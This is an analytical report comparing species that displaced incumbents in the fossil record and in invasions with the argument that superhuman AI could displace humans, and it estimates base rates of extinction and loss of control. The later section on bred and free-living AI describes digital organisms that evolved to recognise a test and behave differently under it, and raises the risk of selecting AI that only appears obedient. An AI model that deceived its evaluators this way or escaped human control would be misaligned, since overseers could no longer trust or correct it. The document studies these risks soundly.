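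### Species that keep the old traits

Wagner and Estabrook (2014), in *Trait-based diversification shifts reflect differential extinction among fossil taxa*, directly examined what happened to the species that lacked the innovation, which none of the tests above did. They used 319 sets of fossil species and genera, including molluscs, trilobites, sea urchins and their relatives, and vertebrates.

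Their method follows pairs of anatomical features. A species with the oldest form of both features is labeled 00. If it evolves a new form of the first feature, it becomes 10. The second feature can then change in a species that is still 00, making it 01, or in a descendant of the 10 species, making it 11. Several species are usually 00 when the first one becomes 10, so the 00 group should produce more descendants, and the second feature should change more often among them. In simulations where traits had no effect on survival or branching, the sequence from 00 to 10 to 11 made up fewer than 40% of the usable cases.

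In the fossils, this sequence was more common than the simulations predicted in 220 of the 319 data sets, where chance alone would give about 160. Of three possible explanations, Wagner and Estabrook's results favored the early disappearance of species with the old features. In a random pair of data sets, the one with the larger excess of this sequence would also show the earlier loss of these species about two-thirds of the time. Wagner and Estabrook did not find that clades were most diverse late in their history, as they should have been if species with the new features multiplied faster, or that early species were unusually alike, as they should have been if the new features made further changes possible.

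The exception was the Cambrian period, 539 to 485 million years ago, when only 11 of 22 data sets showed an excess. Nearly all of those data sets covered trilobites, so the exception may be specific to early trilobites rather than to the period.

This is the strongest general evidence that species with new traits are bad for those with old ones, and it avoids a bias in the usual examples, because nobody chose these features for their fame. But the old forms may have declined because they produced fewer new species, not because more of them died out. Wagner and Estabrook favour competition as the cause, partly because the old forms tended to vanish around the time the new ones appeared, but they cannot rule out that the new forms were just better at surviving environmental crises. The species were also close relatives, which usually occupy similar niches, and most of the features were small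 differences in the shape of a shell or bone. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a radically different newcomer would do to incumbents.

### What a striking new ability implies for incumbents

Nobody knows what share of striking innovations never led to success, because biologists usually start with a successful group and look back for its cause. Wagner (2017), an evolutionary biologist not involved in the fossil study, distinguishes a trait's origin from its later success in an environment where it is useful, and cites evidence that traits often arise before they are useful. Long delays and modest results are common enough among the famous cases that dominance cannot be the normal consequence of a new ability. Incumbents can still be displaced after a long delay, though. C4 grasses were a minor part of the vegetation for some 20 million years before they took over much of the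 tropics.

How newcomers use an innovation is a better guide to the danger they pose to incumbents than how remarkable the innovation is. Bats evolved powered flight more than 50 million years ago, when birds were already flying, yet birds still have about seven times as many species. Most bats fly at night, when few birds are active. Neck-bending turtles had a much less impressive innovation, but they lived in much the same way as the straight-necked turtles they replaced.

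## Whether biological advantages resemble an advantage in general intelligence

The neck-bending turtles were unusual because they apparently gave up little for their advantage. An animal that puts more into one ability normally has less to put into the rest, so most newcomers are better than the incumbent at some things and worse at others. The incumbent can survive wherever the newcomer is worse. General intelligence might be different because it could make a newcomer better at finding food, avoiding danger and almost everything else at once.

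### Trade-offs shared between continents

In *Diversification, biotic interchange, and the universal trade-off hypothesis* (2011), the ecologist David Tilman proposed that similar species all over the world face the same trade-offs, even after millions of years of separate evolution. Tilman (2015), in *Biodiversity*, illustrates the idea with species that compete for two resources.

Suppose one plant can survive on 1 unit of nitrogen and 4 of phosphorus, a second needs 2 of each, and a third needs 4 of nitrogen and 1 of phosphorus. Each plant's two requirements multiply to 4, and the line through all such combinations is the plants' trade-off curve. If the soil varies from place to place, each plant outcompetes the others somewhere. A newcomer on the same curve, needing 3 units of nitrogen and 1.33 of phosphorus, would also outcompete the others somewhere without eliminating any of the other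 three.

A newcomer that needs only 1.5 units of each resource is off the curve. It depletes both until the second plant can't survive anywhere. The other two survive because each needs less of one resource than the newcomer does, but the newcomer's descendants may specialise. A descendant that needed 0.75 units of nitrogen and 3 of phosphorus would eliminate the first plant as well.

If one continent's species had evolved a better trade-off surface than another's, contact between the two should have led to widespread displacement. But Tilman found that similar molluscs, mammals and trees usually coexisted for a million years or more afterward. Where resident species did die out, researchers most often blame a changing climate or a mass extinction. Tilman concludes that the separated regions had almost the same trade-off surface, which counts against Simpson's view that North America's mammals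 had become superior to South America's.

The long coexistence is good evidence against large differences in overall quality, and it agrees with the timing of the South American extinctions. But two species on one continent may have lived in different habitats, and then their coexistence would be weak evidence about which was better. Tilman also cites the finding that new tetrapod families rarely moved into the niches of older ones, which mainly shows that similar families rarely met. He accepts that ecologists have rarely identified the trade-offs among most of the species in a real community. The hypothesis is also about competitors, so it gives no reason to expect prey such as Guam's birds to survive.

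### Newcomers with outside help

A newcomer can escape a trade-off without being better if something else covers its costs. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, model plants that face a trade-off between competing and spreading. They rank the species from the best competitor (1) to the worst. The share of sites that species i occupies, pᵢ, changes at this rate:

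dpᵢ/dt = (cᵢpᵢ + hᵢ)(1 − Σⱼ≤ᵢ pⱼ) − (mᵢ + Σⱼ<ᵢ (cⱼpⱼ + hⱼ))pᵢ

Here c is how fast a species spreads by itself, m is its death rate, and h is the supply of seeds from outside sources such as gardens and pastures. The first part is the sites the species gains, which can be any that neither it nor a better competitor holds. The second part is the sites it loses when its members die or better competitors displace them. Weak competitors survive because they spread faster and reach empty sites first.

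In one run with 20 species, the tenth-best competitor coexisted with all the others when it had no outside seeds. It eliminated three of the ten weaker competitors with an outside supply of 0.025, five with 0.05, and seven with 0.1. The nine better competitors were unaffected. Leaving enemies behind has a similar effect, because it lowers the newcomer's death rate. 473 European plant species that now grow wild in the United States carry, on average, 84% fewer kinds of fungi there than at home.

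These extinctions were simulated, and Catford and colleagues note that most introduced plants never become dominant. The mechanism still matters for AI, which resembles a cultivated plant more than a wild one. People pay for its electricity, build its hardware and make its copies, so it could displace human workers or institutions that it could not have displaced without that help.

### Whether intelligence escapes the trade-offs

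In animals, intelligence involves trade-offs, as other traits do. Tilman lists cognition among the bodily systems that compete for an organism's resources. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses nearly 20% of its energy. In one experiment, guppies bred for larger brains had 19% fewer offspring than those bred for smaller ones.

Enlarging an AI system requires chips and electricity, but it doesn't involve biological trade-offs such as longer pregnancies or smaller litters. Tilman suggests that the trade-offs among living things may be universal because all complex life inherited the same cell chemistry. An amino acid that goes into one protein can't go into another, and a cell that specialises in movement can't also specialise in digestion. If that is the reason, the long record of coexistence between species from different continents is evidence about newcomers made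 of cells. A machine would also face trade-offs, but they need not be the same as those that animals share.

### Brain size and introduced animals

Biologists can test whether intelligence helps newcomers by comparing the brain sizes of species that people have released in new places. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, did this for about 445 introductions of 66 mammal species, of which 77% produced a lasting population. Absolute brain mass made no detectable difference. Species with large brains for their body size did better, even after the team allowed for how many animals people released, how many habitats the species could use, and how closely the species were related.

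The estimated effect was 1.94 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.64. On the most cautious reading of that scale, doubling brain size without changing the body would multiply the odds of success by about 1.8. This would raise an average success rate of 77% to about 86%, which is a useful but far from decisive advantage.

Earlier studies had found that introduced bird species with larger brains were more successful. *Smart Moves* reports the same pattern for amphibians and reptiles in six of seven world regions. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. The pattern does not seem to extend to fish. Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports that success among 39 introduced fish species depended on the number of young and on parental care.

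Alien birds can establish themselves without doing much harm to native species. In *Identifying the factors that determine the severity and type of alien bird impacts*, which covers 113 bird species, the severity of harm was associated mainly with how widely a species had spread and how many habitats it used. But relative brain size was associated with harm through predation, the kind most likely to lead to extinction.

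Brain size is also a rough measure of intelligence. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* tested 203 birds of 15 species. The larger-brained species were better at reaching hidden food, but no better at learning or self-control. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found that birds which invent new ways of feeding make better invaders, but across 144 species the rate of invention was essentially uncorrelated with brain size (r = −0.05). Flexible behaviour therefore probably helps newcomers, but brain size may be a poor guide to how much it helps.

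### Brain size and extinction

Whether intelligence protects an incumbent also matters for the second species argument, since humans would be very intelligent incumbents. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) compared the traits of 474 living species with their status on the Red List of threatened species. For a given body size, mammals with larger brains have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, and both traits are associated with a higher risk of extinction.

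On the model's scale of risk, a one-unit increase in the logarithm of pregnancy length added 0.49 (95% interval 0.08 to 1.05), and the same increase in the logarithm of weaning age added 0.51 (0.16 to 0.81). Once the model included those traits, brain size had an estimated effect of 0.41 (−1.07 to 2.11). The study therefore found no direct effect of brain size overall but could not rule out a substantial one in either direction. In a separate analysis of primates, larger brains were directly associated with higher risk.

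Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, found that mammals with larger brains for their body size were more likely to survive the wave of extinctions that began about 115,000 years ago. They compared 50 extinct species with 291 living ones, and the survivors' brains were 83% larger than those of extinct mammals of the same body size. The gap fell to 53% when they accounted for differences between orders, and to 14% when they used a full family tree to account for how the species were related.

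The smallest figure is probably the fairest. Much of the larger gap arises because whole groups with small brains, such as giant sloths and glyptodonts, died out together. These groups shared other disadvantages, including large bodies, slow breeding and no experience of human hunters. Even after the analysis allowed for body size and ancestry, though, brain size helped to predict which species survived.

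Eric Abelson's two studies also link brain size to extinction risk in opposite directions. Over the past 40 million years, carnivores with larger brains were less likely to go extinct, except among the biggest species, according to UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*. But Stanford reports that among several hundred living mammal species, those with relatively large brains were more likely to be endangered. Asanbe (2026), in *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria*, likewise found that brain mass was the most consistent predictor of risk across different threats.

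Some of the contrast may exist because many of the small-brained species that were easiest to kill are already extinct. The rest probably comes from slow breeding. A clever animal can cope with drought or a new predator by changing its behaviour, but its population will still shrink if hunters kill adults faster than the survivors can raise young. The other great apes' intelligence has not protected them from humans, who are more intelligent and breed about as slowly.

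### Chimpanzees, mice and accumulated culture

These advantages are small next to the human one. Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice suggests that being cleverer does not usually give a species control over others, and mammals' brains were shrinking relative to their bodies when they took over from the dinosaurs. Researchers disagree about what let humans turn a difference in ability into control over other species.

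In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans gained the advantage over their prey because causal reasoning, language and cooperation let them devise new attacks much faster than the prey could evolve new defences. People can design a trap, explain it to one another and use it within days, while deer take many generations to evolve better defences. Chimpanzees also hunt, but they cannot invent methods nearly as quickly or describe them to one another.

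Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied in *The cultural niche* (2011) that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in most of the places humans live. People survive there by copying techniques that earlier generations gradually improved, often without understanding why the techniques work. In the 1840s, all 129 men of John Franklin's Arctic expedition died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older members of an Inuit group in north-west Greenland, and the group lost the knowledge of how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors were as intelligent as their parents, but their numbers fell until other Inuit arrived about forty years later and taught them the skills again.

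Experiments with children support this account. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-olds, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning from others.

Pinker's reasoning is part of the explanation, since someone still had to invent the kayak. But accumulated culture better explains when humans became numerous and powerful. Human brains reached roughly their present size hundreds of thousands of years ago, whereas most of the growth in human numbers and power came in the last ten thousand years.

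AI Impacts lists the role of culture as an objection to the second species argument, since it means that a cleverer individual need not be more powerful. It also notes that a calculator is better at sums than any person but has no power over people. The objection weakens the idea that a single brilliant machine would automatically take over. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because developers train language models on a large share of what people have written down. The knowledge these models lack is mostly what people never wrote down, such as the skills of a technician in a chip factory. A machine without those skills would need the people who have them, as Franklin needed the locals.

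### How AI differs from a living newcomer

Six differences between AI and the newcomers in the fossil record affect how much that record can tell us.

| Difference | Living newcomers | AI | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Improve over many generations | Developers replace models within months | AI |
| Copying | Young must grow, and learn for themselves | A copy starts with everything the original learned | AI |
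| Foresight | Little or none | Could plan around people's countermeasures | Mostly AI |
| Goals | Natural selection produced a drive to survive and breed | Developers try to choose the goals | Humans, if the training works |
| Dependence | Seldom needed the incumbent's help | Needs people for power, chips and repairs | Humans, while it lasts |
| Warning | Incumbents could not see the newcomer coming | People can study AI and restrict it in advance | Humans, if they cooperate |

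The three differences that favour AI are inherent to software or follow from high ability, so they are unlikely to go away. The differences that favour humans all depend on people continuing to do something well. If they fail to, the biological cases understate the danger.

If Pinker is right, speed matters most, because humans overwhelmed other animals by changing tactics within a lifetime while their prey changed over generations. An AI system that improved every few months could likewise overwhelm laws and institutions that take years to change. But people can also change tactics within a lifetime, and can use AI to help, so they would be less helpless than those prey were.

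Copying has a drawback for AI, because identical copies can all fail at once. A newcomer's foresight could also benefit the incumbent. Cyanobacteria could not anticipate the ice or the nutrient shortage that they may have caused, but a newcomer with foresight might avoid such damage. It might also protect the incumbent on purpose, as people protect other species in nature reserves.

The fossil record has few good parallels for a newcomer that depends on the incumbent. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI's dependence on people protects them only until AI can repair itself. AI already does a good deal of work without step-by-step direction. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI ran thousands of agents on a single mathematical problem. But AI still relies on people for electricity, hardware and money.

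### Bred and free-living AI

These cases would resemble AI much more closely if AI began to evolve by natural selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that this may happen soon, because researchers already breed prompts and models by copying the best performers with variations, and some systems can modify or deploy themselves. In their breeder scenario, people decide which systems get copied, as farmers do with cattle. In their ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that spread best become common.

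Experiments with self-copying programs show that the second scenario can produce parasites that nobody designed. In Tierra, a simulation that the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the first program was 80 instructions long. Shorter programs soon evolved that lacked the instructions for copying and used their neighbours' instead. These parasites had nothing that anyone would call intelligence. Müller and colleagues make the same point with rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the behaviour of mammals. They conclude that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence.

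Imperfect control can make matters worse, because it favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The computer scientist Charles Ofria saw this in another simulation. He wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and not copy themselves during it, then copied quickly once back in the main population.

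Breeding is not necessarily safe either. Thousands of years of it made farm animals easier to control, but the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that researchers expect the opposite with AI. Cattle breeders select for milk or meat, which don't help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them. The researchers recommend that humans keep complete, centralised control over the copying of AI systems.

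The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that AI will evolve like a wild organism. Their paper replies to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* extends the reply to Müller and colleagues. They argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Companies and users decide which AI systems survive, and they can select for obedience and against aggression, as people did when they turned wolves into dogs, so even fierce competition between companies would not clearly favour selfish systems. But they agree that AI reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

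The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely people are to lose control of copying. Boudry and Friederich describe the present more accurately, since people still decide which models to train and run. Their comparison with dogs is weaker as a forecast, because breeders can select only for traits they can see. A system that behaved well only during tests would pass them, so developers could end up selecting for systems that merely look obedient, much as Ofria selected for organisms that passed his test.

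### Barnett's case against analogies

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that analogies can help to explain an idea but objects to treating them as evidence. He argues that a vivid comparison gives the impression of a tested model of AI when no such model exists. Comparing AI to an invading species or to aliens, for instance, leaves out that people train it on human data, shape its behaviour deliberately and give it roles in human society.

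People can also easily choose analogies to suit their conclusions. A pessimist can compare AI to the brown tree snake and an optimist can compare it to a golden retriever. Each comparison is accurate in some respect, but we can't tell from either one which respects matter.

Barnett is right about bare comparisons. "Humans did this to gorillas" is a poor argument unless we explain why it happened and whether the same causes would operate again. An argument based on a mechanism is harder to dismiss because we can check whether the mechanism's conditions hold. Competition, for example, eliminates an incumbent only if its niche overlaps enough with the newcomer's. This condition can hold for machines as well as for squirrels, but an argument about machines needs evidence that it does.

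## Turning the cases into a base rate

In 2023 Freitas-Groff collected past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI and used them to estimate how often newcomers eliminate incumbents. This seems to be the first attempt at such an estimate for superhuman AI. The results are priors, meaning starting probabilities before considering arguments specific to AI. Freitas-Groff calls the work "a rough, non-academic exercise".

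### The first estimate

The analysis uses six reference classes, including earlier inventions, defective products and known extinction threats such as asteroids. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of a "relatively superintelligent" species, a class that includes humans, great apes, primates and invasive mammals. Invasive mammals are not necessarily smarter than the animals they meet, but they suddenly bring new abilities to a place. Freitas-Groff leaves out plants and microbes, partly because research on animals is easier to find and follow.

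For each newcomer, we want to know what share of other species died out because of it. The largest of the list's 17 estimates are for humans, and include 67% of the genera of megafauna (large animals) and 50% of megafauna species.

Those losses took thousands of years, so turning them into a fifty-year risk requires an assumption about speed. If AI acts no faster than a living species, the human-based estimates fall to zero, because humans caused no such losses in their first fifty years. If we measure time in computations instead, the estimates apply in full, because fifty years is long enough for AI to do as much computing as humans had done by the time of the extinctions. Mixing the two assumptions gives a fifty-year average about three-quarters as high as the average over a newcomer's whole existence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a probability of extinction is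 uninformative without its time span and assumptions. The estimates here take the size of the loss from biology and its speed from a forecast about computers.

The fifty-year estimates range from 0 to 67%, with a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69% and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524%. A more detailed section of the same document gives these means as 8.24% and 0.907%, so the exact decimals are not reliable. Freitas-Groff starts by weighting the estimates equally, then lowers the weight of those that largely repeat one another and sometimes adjusts the rest by intuition.

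The two means differ so much because large values dominate an arithmetic mean, while tiny values have much more influence on a geometric mean, calculated here from odds. The arithmetic mean of 50% and 0.11%, for example, is 25%, while the geometric mean is about 3%. If each weight is the probability that its estimate is the right one to use, the arithmetic mean is the correct way to combine the estimates under the rules of probability. The 6.69% is therefore the better summary for anyone who accepts the list.

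Freitas-Groff also estimates how much of the resources now available to humans AI would control. Across all the reference classes, the estimates range from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16–26%, compared with means of 0.03–4% for human extinction by 2070. Governments, companies and forecasts of AI's share of the economy raise the overall figure for control. Within the species class, the fifty-year mean for control is 5.99%, slightly below the mean for extinction. Control here includes futures in which AI runs much of the economy to people's benefit, so it is broader than the loss of control that worries Carlsmith.

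### One numerator, many denominators

Most of the 17 estimates divide the same human-caused losses by different numbers. Freitas-Groff knows of no primate other than humans that has caused an extinction, so the average loss per great ape is the human figure divided by the number of great apes. The average for primates is calculated the same way.

| What humans eliminated | Humans alone | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
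|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% (8 species) | 0.11% (450 species) |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% (4 genera) | 0.93% (72 genera) |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34.1% | 4.26% (8 species) | 0.076% (450 species) |
| All mammal species, projected for the next century | 15.9% | 1.99% (8 species) | 0.035% (450 species) |

Each row uses the same estimate of what humans eliminated, or will eliminate, throughout. In the first row, the choice of denominator changes the answer 450-fold. Counting genera instead of species nearly triples the figure for great apes.

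Fourteen of the 17 estimates start from what humans did. In an unweighted average of all 17, before any adjustment for speed, the four undivided human figures account for 82% of the total. Without them, the average drops from about 12% to under 3%. So although the list looks like a broad sample, it mostly reflects the rise of humans, the case that made a broader sample necessary.

Only three estimates involve other newcomers, all of them introduced mammals. Freitas-Groff derives two of these from Blackburn's study of island birds. A bird species' chance of extinction rises by an estimated 0.58 percentage points for each predatory mammal introduced, and by zero for each herbivore. The third estimate, for the eventual effect of a single invasive mammal, is 0.31%. The three estimates average about 0.3%.

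These figures are low partly because they average over many combinations of island, bird and predator, most of which were not deadly. On Guam, one snake species eliminated 10 of the 12 native forest bird species from the wild. The difference between predators and herbivores is more informative than either figure, because it suggests that the danger depends on what a newcomer does to the incumbent.

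### Whether the apes belong in the class

There is good reason to count newcomers that displaced nobody, because if we count a species only after seeing that it displaced others, the base rate will be 100% whatever else happened. Chimpanzees and orangutans are cleverer than nearly all the animals around them, and leaving them out because they are harmless would inflate the base rate.

But the eight great ape species inherited much of their intelligence from a common ancestor, so the seven non-human species are closer to one harmless newcomer than to seven. Counting them as one arrival and humans as another lowers the 50% to 25%.

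The size of the capability gap matters too. The second species argument concerns a newcomer far more capable than the incumbent, so cases where the newcomer had only a modest lead may be a poor guide. Freitas-Groff accepts that the one highly destructive species was also the most intelligent, which could mean that AI threatens humans more than humans threatened other animals.

The zero for apes is also uncertain, because it rests on the absence of known cases, and a species that an early ape eliminated from one forest would be almost impossible to find in the fossil record. The base rate also depends on which cases are included. Freitas-Groff mentions cyanobacteria, and burrowing worms that may have wiped out the Ediacaran fauna (soft-bodied organisms that lived before the Cambrian), but leaves both out of the calculation. Neither was intelligent, but the rats and mongooses in the invasive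 class qualify because of their new abilities, and cyanobacteria and burrowing worms could qualify for the same reason.

Dividing by eight seems defensible as a correction for hindsight, but dividing by 450 is much harder to justify. Freitas-Groff uses 450 as a stand-in for all animals with fairly large brains, reasoning that clever marine mammals make up for the less clever primates. Few people would call most of those animals superintelligent compared with their neighbours.

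Readers of the analysis suggested that the other human species *Homo sapiens* met would be a closer comparison. Their niches overlapped with ours far more than a mammoth's did, and machines might likewise compete with people for more resources than people competed with elephants for. According to the reply, climate change probably drove most of those extinctions, and of roughly 18 species in the genus *Homo*, perhaps one, the Neanderthals, died out because of us. That would be about 6%, close to the arithmetic mean for the species class, but the figure was considered too uncertain to use.

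The rate here also depends on which species are counted. Many of the 18 had vanished before *Homo sapiens* evolved, so our species could not have caused their extinction. At least three others, the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia, were alive within roughly the past 100,000 years, and all three are now extinct. The cause is disputed for each, and the Neanderthals and Denisovans partly merged with us. Still, "none of the three survived" and "one in 18" describe much the same history.

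Another reader worried that any such figure would give a false sense of security, because a superhuman AI would differ too much from any animal. This is an objection to using the reference class at all, so changing the denominator would not address it.

### Later attempts

Later in 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt examined extinctions in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. The fossil record shows about one extinction per species per million years, or a 0.005% risk over fifty years. That figure is an average over all fifty-year periods, most of which brought no dangerous newcomer, while the second species argument is about the risk once one has arrived.

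Steinhardt compares the background rate with the late Quaternary extinctions, between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. At the background rate, about 4% of mammal species would have disappeared in that time, but Steinhardt puts the actual loss at 34% of all mammals. That figure almost certainly refers to larger mammals, like the matching 34.1% in the table above, because most mammal species are small and most small ones survived. Losses among large mammals were still far above the background rate.

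An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, also draws on the fossil record, but humans caused every extinction it uses. It can therefore support the claim that an intelligent newcomer can cause extinctions, but not a claim about how often newcomers do. There seems to have been no estimate with the scope of the 2023 one since.

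### How much a few cases can change an estimate

Suppose we want the chance that a superior newcomer ruins an incumbent, and we start with very little idea of what it is. A common starting point is a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which Freitas-Groff uses for the class of threatening inventions. It works as if we had already seen half a loss and half a survival. After n cases with k losses, the estimate is:

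(k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The rise of humans provides only one case, a loss, which gives an estimate of 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%. The 95% range runs from about 15% to nearly 100%, so the case rules out very little. Ten cases with three losses give 3.5 ÷ 11, or 32%, with a range of roughly 9% to 61%. If we count each great ape separately, we get one loss in eight, which gives 17%.

The choice of prior matters a good deal when there is only one case. A uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then gives 67% instead of 75%. With three losses in ten cases, it gives 33% instead of 32%. More cases therefore make the estimate less dependent on the prior, even when their outcomes differ.

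The formula assumes that the ten cases are independent and that nobody chose them for their outcomes. If they overlap so much that they carry only as much information as four independent cases with the same share of losses, the estimate hardly moves (34%), but its standard deviation grows from about 13 percentage points to 19. If people selected the cases for being dramatic, the estimate is wrong, and adding more cases chosen the same way would make us more confident in it without correcting it.

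### The cases side by side

The table lists 18 meetings between a newcomer and an incumbent from the preceding sections.

| Newcomer | Incumbent | Mechanism | Outcome for the incumbent | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bivalves | Brachiopods | Mass extinction | Lost dominance | Sudden collapse, no full return in 250 million years |
| Cheilostome bryozoans | Cyclostome bryozoans | Overgrowth, with no clear effect on diversity | Lost its majority | Tens of millions of years |
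| Early dinosaurs | Crurotarsans | Apparently other causes | Most lineages extinct, crocodiles survive | About 30 million years |
| Mammals | Dinosaurs | Asteroid impact | Only birds survive | Sudden, after more than 100 million years together |
| Neck-bending turtles | Straight-necked turtles | Filling vacancies | Extinct, region by region | Millions of years per region |
| Cats and other carnivores | Two older dog subfamilies | Competition | Extinct | Millions of years |
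| Flowering plants | Conifers | Competition, then cooling | Fewer species, smaller range | About 100 million years |
| Northern carnivorans | Sparassodonts | Probably loss of prey and a changing climate | Extinct | About 14 million years |
| Northern mammals | South America's other mammals | Unsettled | About half the genera lost | A few million years |
| Pacific molluscs | Atlantic molluscs | Invasion after earlier extinctions | Mostly survived | About 3.5 million years |
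| Land plants | Late Devonian sea life | Possibly loss of oxygen in the water | About three-quarters of species extinct | Tens of millions of years, with sudden pulses |
| Cyanobacteria | Anaerobes | Oxygen as waste | Lost the surface, survive elsewhere | Up to two billion years |
| Archaeal host | Ancestor of mitochondria | Merger | Absorbed | Hundreds of millions of years |
| Grey squirrels | Red squirrels in England and Wales | Virus and competition | Gone from most areas | Three or four years locally, over a century in all |
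| Brown tree snake | Guam's forest birds | Predation | Ten of 12 gone from the wild | About 35 years |
| Nile perch | Lake Victoria's cichlids | Predation | About 40% of species lost | Two decades |
| Cats and foxes | Australia's mammals | Predation | Many of 40 extinctions | About two centuries |
| Foreign plants | New Zealand's native plants | Competition | Three of about 2,000 species extinct | About two centuries so far |

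Three of the 18 incumbents (17%) are extinct as whole groups. The newcomer probably contributed to two of those extinctions, the turtles' and the dogs' (11%). If losing means losing dominance, independence or at least half of the species or genera, 14 incumbents lost (78%), and the newcomer probably contributed in seven of those cases (39%). The rate therefore ranges from 11% to 78% depending on which losses count, and classifying the table's doubtful rows differently would change these numbers.

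The intervals in the last column aren't measured uniformly either. For the dinosaurs, the interval runs from their first fossils to the first ecosystems they dominated. *Digestive contents and food webs record the advent of dinosaur supremacy* puts this at about 30 million years. For Guam, the interval runs from the snake's arrival until most of the birds were gone.

### Species, clades and shared causes

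The table's rows mix a single species, whole clades and entire faunas, and a large group is harder to eliminate than a single species. If each of 20 species in a clade independently had a 50% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all of them would be about one in a million, so the clade would almost always appear in the table as a survivor. The survival of clades is less reassuring than it looks because humanity is a single species, and a large population doesn't protect it in the way that having many well-separated species protects a clade.

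Many of the cases also share a cause. The Guam birds fell to one species of snake, so they count as one case, not ten. Mass extinctions caused much of the loss among the brachiopods, the dinosaurs and probably the crurotarsans. The sparassodonts belonged to the same South American fauna as the row below them and lived through the same cooling. Counting the 18 rows as ten independent cases would be generous.

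### Newcomers that left no trace

A newcomer that arrived, failed and died out within a few thousand years will usually be missing from the fossil record. Suppose 20 of every 100 newcomers ruin an incumbent, and palaeontologists know about all 20 of those but only 20 of the 80 that failed. The known cases would then suggest a rate of 50%, when the true rate is 20%.

Large datasets don't necessarily solve this. Michael Benton's later analysis of four-limbed vertebrates sorted 840 families by diet, habitat and region, but it listed singleton families without categorising them, according to the University of Bristol's *Fossil tetrapod families*. It is sensible to leave out such thinly represented families when there is little to classify, but we would expect a short-lived failure to look like one of them. Some failures do leave fossils, such as the many early animals of the Cambrian explosion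 that died out without descendants, according to Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*.

The missing failures matter less if those newcomers were not superior, because the base rate we want covers only superior newcomers. But biologists often judge superiority by who won. If every newcomer that failed counts as inferior because it failed, superior newcomers always win by definition. An independent measure, such as how much food a species can harvest or how well it does in experiments, would avoid this circular reasoning, but we lack one for most fossil groups.

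The well-known cases also tend to be ones in which the incumbent lost its place. *The old and the new plankton* lists these famous replacements: brachiopods by bivalves, dinosaurs by mammals, straight-necked turtles by flexible-necked ones, and hybodonts, an extinct group of sharks, by modern sharks. No equally famous list exists of newcomers that established themselves without displacing incumbents. It would include bats, which took to the air without displacing birds, and most foreign plants.

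Records of introduced species come closest to a proper count, because biologists note many arrivals whether or not they do harm. Of the species that people have established in new places, 218 are known to have eliminated a native species from an area. That is 0.6% of the total and 6% of those with documented harm to nature. The first figure is probably too low, because few established species have been studied closely. Both figures describe newcomers in general, most of which have no large advantage over the species they meet.

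### Half the species is not a 50% chance

If 50% of megafauna species were lost, a species drawn at random from the list had an even chance of disappearing, but the risk may have differed from species to species. Suppose 50 of 100 species are large and breed slowly, and hunters eliminate all of those and none of the rest. The average loss is 50%, but the risk was 100% for the large, slow-breeding species and zero for the others.

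The real losses were similarly uneven. As Steinhardt points out, they were heaviest among large mammals and lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans and could adapt to them. To apply the average to humanity, we would need to know which kind of species humans most resemble. Like many of the species that died out, humans are large, breed slowly and have no experience of a more intelligent rival. But they also live on every continent, can eat almost anything and number more than eight billion, which none of the megafauna could match.

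Those strengths protect humans better against extinction than against loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that killing billions of people would not be extinction if anyone survived. A large population spread around the world makes survivors more likely, but it doesn't ensure that they stay in control. Gorillas could be ten times as numerous and still have no control over what happens to their forests.
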